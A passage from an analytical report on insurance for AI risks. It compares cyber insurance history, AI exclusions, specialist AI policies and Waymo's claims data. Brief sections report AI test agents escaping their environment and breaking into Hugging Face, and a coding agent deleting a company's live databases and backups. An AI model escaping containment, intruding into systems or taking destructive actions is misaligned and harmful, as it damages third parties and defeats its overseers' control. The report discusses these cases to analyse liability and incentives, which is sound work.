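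The insurer Chubb applied the same idea more precisely with its "neglected software" term, under which the customer bears a larger share of a loss the longer it has left a known flaw unfixed. Chubb (2021) acknowledged that even a well-run company may need more than a week to test a software update, and Westchester (2021), a Chubb business, promised full cover for the first 45 days. After an attack, the insurer only has to establish which flaw the attacker used, when a fix came out and whether the company had installed it, so it doesn't need to inspect the customer's network before selling the policy.

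This term applies Holmstrom's result about signals, because the customer's share depends on evidence of its own care as well as on the size of the loss. AI insurers could copy it fairly easily for some failures. If a developer publishes a fix for a fault in its model and a deployer keeps running the old version for six months, the deployer could bear more of any resulting loss. Such a term wouldn't help with undiscovered faults or faults that have no fix.

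Insurers also reduced their own stake, which gave them less reason to pay for proper inspections. GAO found that insurers had cut coverage limits for riskier sectors such as health care and education. Marsh's *UK cyber insurance trends H1 2021* (2021) says that many insurers halved the cover they would offer a customer.

The new requirements didn't entirely solve the questionnaire problem either, because insurers were still relying on companies' own attestations. Brown & Brown notes that some insurers had built scoring tools, but these used the answers on application forms. Covington reports that insurers were also asking for vulnerability scans, which check a company's systems for known flaws. Trout says that insurers have since begun scanning customers continuously, helped by cloud companies that already hold much of the information. This is an improvement because a scan can show that a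 company has stopped updating its software halfway through the policy year.

### Safer companies or safer customers?

Insurers clearly changed what they asked for, but it is harder to show that this made companies more secure. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor authentication standard, but gives no data. Insurers probably contributed, but the ransomware attacks also gave companies a strong reason to act. Covington notes that the US cybersecurity agency had published its own ransomware guidance in September 2020.

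Recent claims figures are mixed. Insurance Business' *Insurers continue to boost cybersecurity oversight and investment* reports that the number of claims held steady in the first half of 2025, while their average size fell by more than half and the number of large losses fell by about 30 percent. It attributes this to investment in security and better responses to attacks at larger insured companies. But Cybersecurity Dive cites figures from the broker Aon showing that the average ransomware claim rose from about $374,000 in 2024 to $713,000 in 2025.

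Both sets of figures can be true, since one covers all cyber claims over six months and the other covers ransomware claims over a year. The average size of a claim is also a poor measure of security, because if better defences stop the simple attacks, mainly the serious ones are left. If an insurer went from 100 claims averaging $374,000 to 40 averaging $713,000, its average claim would nearly double while its total claims fell from $37.4 million to $28.5 million.

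Selection is a bigger difficulty, because an insurer can improve its results by choosing safer customers without making anyone safer. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies. Fifty have multi-factor authentication and a 2 percent chance of an attack each year, and fifty don't and have a 6 percent chance. If the insurer stops covering the companies without multi-factor authentication, the expected attack rate among its customers falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, even if no company has improved its security.

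| What the companies do | Attacks per 100 insured companies | Attacks on all 100 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4 | 4 |
| The 50 refused companies change nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Half of the refused companies add the safeguard and get cover again | 2 | 3 |

The insurer's claims halve whether or not the companies it refused add the safeguard, but attacks fall only if some of them do. To find out whether they did, researchers need to follow the companies that lost cover, and insurers have no reason to collect data on them.

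Surveys of policyholders have the same weakness. ITPro's *Want cheaper cyber insurance?* describes a survey by the broker Howden in which security leaders said they got better prices because they had improved their resilience. This suggests that insurers now reward security more than they did in 2012. But companies that were improving their security anyway would say the same thing, and a broker benefits when customers believe that insurance rewards good security. The article also quotes a security executive, Ilia Kolochenko, who says some companies moved their insurance budgets into security after insurers refused their claims. If so, the refusals may have improved those companies' security more than the policies did.

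There is still little research that follows companies before and after they buy cyber insurance. It gives some reason to think that buying insurance doesn't lead to more ransomware attacks, but also that some companies buy it instead of improving their defences.

Theory suggests one reason the evidence might look mixed. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* models a company that can buy insurance in a competitive market and finds that in most cases being insured makes it do less to prevent a breach but more to limit the damage afterwards. An insured company, which often gets access to investigators and lawyers through its policy, might therefore suffer more breaches but lose less in each one. A deployer with AI insurance could behave similarly, testing its chatbot less before release but correcting mistakes faster when customers complain.

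The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance-industry body, says the evidence suggests that cyber insurers influence their customers' security. It cites the finding that 92 percent of the losses customers reported fell within their cover, but this shows only that policies tend to cover what customers think they do. The Geneva Association is more cautious in its full report, where it calls cyber insurance a "still under-realised" way of governing the risk and says that many incidents still come from weak passwords, unpatched software and other preventable faults.

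Cyber insurance can also affect people who never buy it. Criminals have more reason to demand a ransom if they know that insurers will pay, and the payments fund attacks on other companies. Covington reports that the insurer AXA stopped covering ransom payments in new French policies after officials raised this concern. Trout adds that when one company strengthens its defences, attackers may move on to a weaker one. Most AI accidents involve no criminal, but the same problem could arise if attackers learned to hijack companies' AI agents for ransom.

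### Rules set in advance

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that liability may change AI companies' behaviour a little, but that "only ex ante regulation", meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, is likely to change much about how they test and protect their systems. They want governments to require reports of AI failures and start experimenting with compulsory audits and tests. Otherwise, they expect insurers to favour safeguards that look good in court over ones that work. They make an exception for risks with frequent, visible accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, which insurers may learn to price.

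Schwarcz and Wolff's case is strong for the period up to 2019. Insurers had seventeen years after the California law to find out which defences worked, and ransomware still surprised them. The case is weaker for the years that followed, because once ransomware became expensive, insurers agreed on several safeguards and charged much more to companies without them. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require multi-factor authentication, but argue that insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. That is a fair criticism, though a regulator choosing safeguards in 2021 would have lacked the same evidence, and they concede that regulators face many of the same difficulties.

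Trout thinks cyber insurance started slowly and then made real progress. He cites continuous scanning and the agreement on multi-factor authentication as evidence that insurers can find measures that last. He also argues that cyber insurers have priced the total risk well, even if they misjudge individual companies. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused about $60 million in insured losses and the NotPetya attack about $3 billion, yet the industry's loss ratio that year was 32.4 percent.

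The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. American cyber premiums rose from $2.1 billion in 2016 to $3.1 billion in 2019, so a loss ratio of 32.4 percent means claims of about $1 billion at most, a third of the losses from NotPetya alone. Most of those losses must have fallen on foreign policies, other kinds of insurance, or the victims themselves. GAO notes that several NotPetya victims claimed on their property policies, and that some insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that exclude acts of war. Cyber insurers may have done well in 2017 because others paid for most of the damage. AI insurers could also mistake low claims for low risk if early AI losses fall on policies written without AI in mind.

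It would also be hard to find a counterpart to multi-factor authentication for AI. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence to insurers, classified 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cyber safeguard would have helped in 329 of them (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Multi-factor authentication can verify who is using a system, but not whether a chatbot's answer about a refund is correct. This is one person's classification, and it covers only safeguards designed for hacking. It suggests that AI insurers can't reuse the cyber checklist, but other measures, such as having staff check refund answers, might have prevented some of these incidents.

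Ransomware may also have been an unusually easy case. The company that buys the policy loses its files and perhaps weeks of business, so it notices at once and tells its insurer. The theft of personal data mainly hurts other people, and insurers covered it for more than a decade without learning much about prevention. AI liability is more like data theft. A passenger who gets a wrong answer about a fare from an airline's AI may never find out, and the airline has little reason to look for the mistake.

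Schwarcz and Wolff largely agree with Trout on what to do about this. Both welcome California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law that requires large AI companies to report their safeguards, and Trout says that disclosure laws made it harder for cyber insurers and their customers to hide their failures. The history of cyber insurance supports them. Insurers started with data breaches largely because the law made companies report them, and they had no comparable record of ransomware attacks. The US government did not pass a law requiring critical industries to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting in Washington.

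## What do AI insurance policies cover, exclude and reward?

Cyber insurance developed as insurers removed digital losses from their ordinary business policies and sold cover for them separately. They are now doing the same with AI, though the exclusions are well ahead of the new cover. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026.

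CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America and are "regulating by withdrawal". Insurers eventually offered older industries cover in exchange for precautions, but most have so far only reserved the right to refuse cover for AI.

The approvals let insurers exclude AI, but they don't show how many policies already do. AIG, for example, has secured the option but says it has no current plans to use it. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that AIG adopts the industry's standard forms automatically, as Hindustan Times reports. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, thinks the filings are probably a prelude to wider use of the exclusions, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026).

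### The standard exclusions and the "absolute" one

Most American insurers use policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that a business buys against claims by outsiders. One part of the policy covers bodily injury and property damage, and another covers "personal and advertising injury", meaning defamation and similar wrongs.

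Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) if they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the coverage for a company's products and finished work. If a shop's chatbot told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products, a policy with CG 40 48 could still pay for the injury, but one with CG 40 47 would not. Neither policy would pay if the chatbot falsely called a supplier a fraud.

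None of the three would have changed anything for Air Canada. Moffatt lost money but suffered no injury, so a general liability policy wouldn't ordinarily have covered the claim. Companies insure against that kind of loss with errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in their services.

Some insurers are also narrowing those policies. W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion removes coverage for any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", according to a National Law Review article on healthcare claims. Philadelphia Insurance has drafted a narrower exclusion for technology companies, which applies to content they create for others with generative AI. Hamilton Select's exclusion for professionals applies to claims involving the insured's own use of generative AI.

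Berkley's wording is very broad. CSIS points out that a claimant only has to allege that AI played a part, however weakly, for the insurer to invoke the exclusion. This could backfire, because claimants who want the insurer's money will have a reason to leave AI out of their complaint. Courts may also limit such clauses, since they generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and a definition of AI that includes predictive text is easy to attack. A second National Law Review article notes that courts have yet to test the blanket exclusions.

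Exclusions for AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text, may come next. According to CSIS, ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting them. In October a Verisk spokeswoman said only that the company was weighing further optional exclusions, including for agents.

That month Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposes such exclusions. As the largest insurance broker, it can move a lot of business, so the threat has some force as long as enough insurers still cover AI. Marsh also makes money by arranging cover and would lose business if insurers generally withdrew it. Studer accepts in the letter that AI agents create "genuinely novel exposures" which brokers, insurers and clients will have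 to work out together.

### Cover that neither names nor excludes AI

Most companies with insurance for AI losses have it by accident. Their policies predate generative AI or don't mention it, so a loss falls under the usual terms. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that it accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, gave a similar figure in July 2026 for insurers' exposure to AI agents. Its report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, had co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, the report places most of the exposure in four kinds of policy: cyber, directors' and officers', general liability, and errors and omissions for technology companies.

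Both firms make money from selling AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The figure must also be rough, because insurers can't count the AI risk in their policies without knowing which customers use AI. A 2025 survey of 144 market participants by the association of Lloyd's insurers found that insurers collect little data on this. But the general picture is plausible, since almost every company bought its current kinds of cover before it used a chatbot.

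The insurer never asked about the AI system, so silent cover works much like the flat premium in the earlier $10 million example, where the deployer skipped its safety work.

However, silent cover may not pay at all, and the buyer often can't know in advance whether it will. The National Law Review's healthcare article describes an AI scribe that invents a note about a patient, who then dies after a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the professional policy should pay. If the software filled in a prescription order by itself, the insurer may argue that nobody provided a professional service. General liability insurance excludes professional services, and cyber insurance mainly covers breaches.

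Cyber insurers have a similar difficulty with agents. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a software company, deleted the company's live databases and their backups in nine seconds. Cyber policies assume an intruder, but the agent had valid credentials, so there may be no insured event, as Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* explains. The more a company lets AI do without a person, the less likely its older policies are to pay. That uncertainty may give some deployers an unintended reason to keep a person involved.

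Insurers can end a policy's silence on AI by either confirming or excluding cover. Cyber insurers have mostly confirmed it, unlike general liability insurers. Leading cyber insurers now add clauses confirming that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. Some of these clauses have a low sublimit, so they can provide less cover than they seem to. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover that might get only $500,000 for an AI claim. The law firm Fenwick adds that insurers are narrowing cover through new definitions and application questions, without a clause that anyone would recognise as an AI exclusion.

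CSIS cites a chart from the Geneva Association, adapted from Aon's work, that shows which of eight common kinds of business insurance cover each of 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 13 offer cover, 9 offer limited cover and 90 offer none. The count of 90 exaggerates the gap in cover, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk. If exactly one policy covered each of the 14 risks, 98 combinations would still offer none. The more serious problem is that some risks have no cover under any of the eight.

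### Why insurers hesitate

The Geneva Association also scored generative AI against the nine tests insurers use to decide whether they can insure a risk, and it failed three outright. Two of these were the largest possible loss, since a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of policyholders at once, and information, because the customer knows how it uses AI but the insurer doesn't. CSIS also stresses how widely AI losses vary, from the C$812 Air Canada owed Moffatt to the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Insurers can't base a premium on an average loss when losses vary this much.

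Chubb takes a calmer view in its guide for buyers, *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*. It expects many AI incidents to lead to familiar claims for fraud, bad advice, defamation or injury, and advises buyers to treat AI as multiplying existing risks. On this view, insurers already know what a defamation claim costs and only need to learn how much more often AI causes one. That is probably right for a chatbot at a single company, but it doesn't help with a fault that affects thousands of companies on the same day. Chubb has itself filed for the option to exclude AI.

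### Munich Re insures accuracy

A few insurers sell cover written for AI. The oldest product is Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018, which pays when a model performs worse than an agreed standard. The Royal Gazette, a Bermudian newspaper, reports that Munich Re offers a version with the insurer Mosaic in which that standard depends on the model and on the AI company's guarantee to its customer.

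Suppose a company sells software that reads invoices, guarantees 95 percent accuracy, and promises to pay the customer $100 for each error over the limit. On 100,000 invoices, the guarantee allows 5,000 errors. If the software makes 8,000, the company owes the customer $300,000, and the policy covers that sum, less any deductible. The insurer settles the claim from measured performance, so it doesn't have to find out who was careless. Reinsurance News reports that this lets it pay without a long investigation.

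Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover, and the version with Mosaic offers up to €15 million. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessment starts with how the customer develops the model, and "the quality of the model and its performance stability determine the premium". The buyer must at least keep measuring the model's accuracy, since a claim depends on those measurements.

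This account comes from the seller and gives no rates. But the principle is sound, because it rewards a better result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. It suits tasks where errors are frequent and cause losses of similar size, but accuracy is a poor guide to harm when only one error in a million kills someone.

### Armilla and Testudo insure against claims

Armilla sells a broader policy on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. Armilla AI (2026) says it covers up to $25 million for each organisation. The policy pays for other people's losses from invented or inaccurate answers, as well as wrong decisions by AI agents, data leaks through an AI system's outputs, property damage, and the cost of defending against investigations under AI laws. A deployer with the airline's problem would want this kind of policy because it covers claims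 from customers who lose only money.

Armilla says that each policy comes with a certification of the AI system and a risk report, and that it draws on more than 500 earlier evaluations. Dawson and Wahl (2026), who work at Armilla, write in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* that test results and compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, affect the terms and the price. They argue that this "rewards prevention", but they don't say how large the reward is, or what happens to the terms if a company stops complying halfway through the year.

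Testudo launched its product in January 2026 for medium and large companies that use generative AI. The policy applies to legal claims brought against the buyer during the policy period. AgentInsured (2026), an anonymous market guide, puts the coverage limit at $9.25 million, but Testudo does not seem to have publicly confirmed this figure.

Testudo sets its terms largely from data on lawsuits. It has counted a 978 percent rise in the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI between 2021 and 2025. Such data can show which industries and uses attract claims, but it is little help in judging whether a particular company's chatbot is reliable. The approach also ties the insurer's interest to lawsuits, which can fall without any fall in harm, so a company whose AI makes many small, unnoticed errors would look like a good customer.

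### AIUC certifies before it insures

AIUC requires more of its buyers, who must first have their AI agents certified against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard has more than 50 controls covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. The insurance pays when an agent causes harm, and Fortune (2025) gives the example of a sales agent that accidentally exposes customers' personal information. Coverage goes up to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

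The first company to get a policy this way was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and the voice agents that other businesses use for customer service. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says ElevenLabs' product went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures modelled on real incidents. The announcement says the tests proved the product's robustness, but it doesn't give how many the product failed.

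An AI agent that passes 5,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.06 percent on such tests, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If ordinary conversations were as hard as the tests, an airline whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month could see up to 600 failures a month. Ordinary conversations are usually easier, so the real number should be lower, but the tests can't rule out the rare, serious failure that would cost an insurer the most.

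AIUC-1 is also unusual in requiring further checks after the first test. The certified company undergoes an audit each year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Schellman (2026), an audit firm, collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the tests and issues the certificate. Quarterly tests are better than a single check before the policy begins. It isn't clear whether a failed test would end the insurance or only the certificate.

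*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a review on a security blog, identifies several weaknesses in the standard. AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the company chooses which system to put forward and how much of its surroundings to include. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the product, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The review compares this to credit rating agencies, which gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while being paid by the companies they rated.

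AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if they certified unsafe agents, because they insure them. But Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the policies are issued by Beazley, a large insurer, so Beazley has to pay the claims. AIUC would still lose business and reputation after a run of bad claims, but unless it also shares the losses, its stake is smaller than the founders' answer implies. Beazley also has to trust tests that somebody else ran.

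### Harbor, and what other insurers offer

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that announced $10 million of funding in October 2026, combines insurance with a control system. The fullest account is Exame's interview with Harbor's co-founder Jesús Santos, *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026), and almost all of it is his own description.

The customer gives Harbor access to the agent's design, including its tools and permissions, and to the logs of its past decisions. Harbor estimates how often the agent fails and what each failure could cost, starting from a list of 45 risks. It also checks the agent's actions before they happen. In Santos's hypothetical example, a bank requires a person to approve refunds above $5,000. If its agent tries to refund $7,200, Harbor's software blocks the payment and passes the case to an employee.

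The insurance covers six kinds of failure: wrong answers, unauthorised actions, discrimination, broken contracts, data leaks, and intellectual property infringement or defamation. Santos says that the policy still pays when Harbor's own controls fail. He also says that Harbor measures the agent again whenever its model, tools or data change, and adjusts the price accordingly. This is the closest of the arrangements on sale to a premium that depends on care. But Santos didn't name the insurers that carry the risk or disclose the limits, deductibles or prices. He also didn't confirm how many paying customers Harbor has in Latin America, one of its three regions.

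| Policy | What triggers payment | Highest limit reported | How the seller assesses the system | What the buyer must keep doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | Accuracy below an agreed threshold | $50 million | Review of development and performance | Measure accuracy |
| Armilla | Claims over AI errors, agents' decisions, leaks and other listed harms | $25 million | Evaluation, certification and evidence from others | Nothing announced |
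| Testudo | Legal claims over generative AI | $9.25 million, unconfirmed | Mainly lawsuit data | Nothing announced |
| AIUC | Harm caused by a certified agent | $50 million | More than 5,000 simulations and an audit | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit, at least for the certificate |
| Harbor | Six listed kinds of agent failure | Undisclosed | Tests and logs of real decisions | Share data and accept a new price after each change |

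Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policy covers companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. This leaves out most deployers, perhaps because an insurer can learn much more from a company that controls the model. Cowbell will start selling a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses in January 2027. It will pay when an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval, exposes data or gives wrong or unsafe answers, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

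### Does any named safeguard lower the price?

No insurer appears to have published a premium discount, deductible or co-insurance rate for AI that depends on a specific safety measure, such as human approval of large refunds. Several sellers do say that safer systems cost less to insure. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that AIUC ties the cost and availability of its insurance to audit results, and Munich Re, Armilla and Harbor make similar statements.

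The closest thing to a figure for AI insurance discounts comes from an advertisement by Kovrr, which sells software that records and estimates a company's AI risks. *Receive Up to a 20% Discount on Your AI Insurance Premium* offers the discount only to companies that buy this software, and it names no insurer or policy.

Older lines of insurance show what documented evidence would look like. The Michigan premiums depended on a fuel tank's age and wall construction, so a gas station owner could work out whether to buy a new tank. Chubb's "neglected software" term did something similar for cyber losses.

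Commercial insurers negotiate many policies in private, so some buyers may already receive undisclosed discounts. A private discount can still influence a company that asks for quotes with and without a safeguard, but not one that designs its system a year before it talks to an insurer. Outsiders also can't check whether the insurer is rewarding a useful precaution or a well-written policy document.

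Joerg Proeve, a consultant who audits insurers, explains in Insurance Thought Leadership why published rates are hard to produce. An insurer needs to know that a test result predicts how often losses occur, how large they are, and how they add up across its customers. Suppose an agent's error rate on refunds falls from 2 percent to 1 percent in a test. The insurer would still need to know whether claims would halve, whether the remaining errors are the expensive ones, and whether all its customers use the same model. Proeve has seen no public demonstration linking a test result to all three. He says that most underwriters look at governance instead, such as who approves a new system, and that the price of ordinary technology policies still depends on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims.

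Proeve gives two further reasons why insurers don't look more closely. Customers fear that an insurer will use their internal data against them in a dispute, and an insurer that finds a weakness and doesn't act on it may itself face a claim. Proeve says he learned the second reason at a cyber insurance company. He also objects that test results from Armilla and AIUC aren't independent, because the tester also sells the cover. This matters a great deal to a customer or regulator who relies on the certificate, but less for setting a price, because a company that has to pay the claims has no reason to deceive itself about the risk.

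Trout, Dattani and Kvist of AIUC concede in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that insurers who can't accurately model a technology's risks can't effectively reward good behaviour. They think AIUC can supply the missing models, and in the meantime they point to access to insurance as an incentive. If a software company must pass AIUC's tests to get the cover it needs to win large customers, it has a reason to add the safeguards even without a discount. The same incentive seems to have worked on Texas drillers, but they couldn't operate without a bond, whereas an AI company can still sell to customers who don't ask for a policy.

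Suppose Kovrr's 20 percent discount were real and applied to the earlier deployer, which would pay $1 million a year for full cover if it skipped its safety work. The discount would save it $200,000, less than the $300,000 the work costs, so it would still skip the work. A premium that matched the risk would fall by 60 percent. But a modest discount can have more effect when combined with co-insurance. If the deployer kept 25 percent of each loss, its premium would be $750,000 and the discount would save it $150,000. The work would also save it an average of $150,000 a year on the losses it kept, so the two savings together would just cover the cost. With no discount, it would have to keep 50 percent of each loss to break even on the work. AI insurers can therefore improve safety without perfect prices, provided they leave the buyer with a substantial part of the loss. However, the co-insurance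 rates in their policies are as hard to find as the discounts.

### Who would pay for the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had contained the breach.

The victim of such an attack is in a better position. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access whether a person or a program is behind it. A victim's policy could therefore pay to investigate the attack and restore data, compensate for lost business, and perhaps cover claims by the victim's customers. Many cyber policies exclude attacks by foreign governments, but few have AI exclusions that would apply here. Stewarts expects brokers and buyers to strongly resist any AI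 exclusion, since it could remove much of the reason to buy the policy.

The operator, meaning the company running the agents, has several policies that might respond and can't be sure of any of them:

- Its cyber policy mainly covers attacks on its own systems. It would cover harm to another company only if it includes "system failure" and the facts fit that definition.
- Errors-and-omissions cover generally requires a wrongful act. The claimant would have to show that the operator was careless, for example in how it confined the agents or reacted once they got out, and it wouldn't be enough that the agents had gone rogue.
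- General liability cover depends on what the victim sues for. It usually covers damage to tangible property, and a break-in to a computer system may damage none. An AI exclusion would remove whatever cover remained.
- Directors' and officers' cover could respond if shareholders or regulators accused executives of managing the risk badly or hiding it.

Insurers could also refuse to pay because the harm was deliberate. Most policies exclude harm that the insured intends, and the agents in this case pursued the break-in over some time. Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind, so an operator that neither authorised nor expected the attack didn't intend it. That seems the better reading, but it makes what the staff knew more important. An insurer would have a stronger argument if the operator had seen its agents attempt something similar in earlier tests and carried on. The exclusion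 would therefore give operators some incentive to act on warnings, since those that ignored one could lose cover, while those that didn't expect the attack would keep it.

According to CSIS, an analysis of the incident with input from about 700 security executives included advice for companies to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

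How much the insurer pays could then depend on the number of events. Suppose an operator owes $16 million for attacks by its agents, and its policy has a $1 million deductible and a $5 million limit for each event. For two attacks that cost $8 million each, the insurer pays $5 million if they count as one event and $10 million if they count as two, unless a yearly cap applies. For twenty attacks that cost $800,000 each, it pays $5 million if they count as one event and nothing if they count as twenty, because each loss is below the deductible. Stewarts warns that thousands of agent actions could be one event, several, or a series with a common cause.

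This uncertainty may make an operator more careful, because it can't count on anyone else to pay. But the operator feels that pressure only if it owes the money. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for defence. OpenAI hadn't agreed when CSIS published its account. A liability policy pays what the insured legally owes, so it would be unlikely to cover such a voluntary contribution. If the victim's cyber insurer pays and neither it nor the victim recovers the money from the operator, the loss falls on that insurer and, through higher premiums, on companies that had no part in the tests.

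### Full exposure without a price

Critics often object that blanket exclusions leave a deployer with the whole loss and no guidance on how to avoid one. CSIS makes a version of this argument, and *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to require testing, documentation and monitoring instead of excluding AI.

The first half of the complaint is also what appeals to people who want AI companies to have skin in the game. An exclusion restores the reason to be careful that silent cover at a flat premium takes away. In the $10 million example, the solvent deployer goes back to doing its safety work, but the one with only $4 million still skips it. The poorer company's victims are worse off under the exclusion, because they lose the insurer's money and can collect only what the company has.

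Insurance can also help a deployer choose between safeguards. Suppose two vendors each offer the solvent deployer a safeguard for $300,000 a year. One would cut the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 4 percent, and the other only to 9 percent. Without insurance, the deployer wants the first one but may not know which it is. If it picks the second, it spends $300,000 to save $100,000 in expected losses. It can't easily learn from its own experience, because it expects an accident only once in ten years. An insurer with claims from hundreds of deployers could tell the two apart, and would take $600,000 off the premium for the first and $100,000 for the second.

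Few, if any, AI insurers could tell deployers' safeguards apart in 2026. An insurer that can't do so would offer the same discount for all of them, or none, and the deployer would learn nothing from it. So exclusions have not yet deprived deployers of much useful guidance. techUK (2026) reports a trade body panel's view that premiums and exclusions both create commercial incentives for better governance. That can be true of a narrow exclusion. If a policy excluded only refunds that no employee had approved, the deployer would know to have an employee approve every refund. But Berkley's wording treats a chatbot whose answers staff check every day like one that nobody has looked at since its launch. The surest way to keep cover under it is not to use AI, and even that may fail if a supplier uses it.

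An exclusion could also push deployers toward the specialist insurers, which do test systems. This happened in cyber insurance, and there seems to be demand for AI cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than 90 percent wanted cover for AI risks, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But their answers didn't commit them to buying it, and Proeve describes the premiums collected so far for dedicated AI liability insurance as immaterial.

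The larger drawback of blanket exclusions is that insurers who pay no AI claims won't learn which safeguards prevent them. Insurers learned to charge more for old fuel tanks because they had paid for leaks, and cyber insurers began requiring multi-factor authentication after they had paid for ransomware attacks.

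## Has the safety record of automated driving changed what insurers charge?

The safety record of automated driving has so far had little effect on what insurers charge. One American insurer charges about half as much per mile when Tesla's system is driving, but an association of insurers says the data don't yet justify separate prices. If claims data can set the price of insuring any AI system, it should happen first with cars, because crashes are common and every car records how far it has travelled. Car insurers also already pay for crashes in which a computer was driving, so they don't need a new kind of policy to learn what this use of AI costs them.

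### Waymo's claims record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. Insurers mostly pay such claims when their own customer was at fault, so the number of claims is a rough measure of how many crashes a driver caused.

Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) covers 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would be expected to have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, based on Swiss Re's records of more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo therefore had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. Compared with newer cars that have aids such as automatic emergency braking, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer.

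Two injury claims is a very small number, and both were still open at the time. But even if Waymo was lucky and its true rate would normally produce seven claims over this distance, that would still be about 73 percent fewer than human drivers would have.

The human baseline is less certain. An earlier study by the two companies, over 3.8 million miles, found 0.78 property claims per million miles for Waymo and 3.26 for human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) objects that Swiss Re had to estimate how far its insured drivers travelled. This is a fair criticism, but the gap is too wide for it to matter much. If people had driven 20 percent further than Swiss Re estimated, the reduction in claims would fall from 76 to 71 percent. They would have to have driven about four times as far to erase it.

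Both companies gain from a good result, because Waymo needs the public and regulators to trust its cars and Swiss Re can sell cover for driverless fleets. Waymo also announced the larger study after submitting the paper to a journal but before it was accepted.

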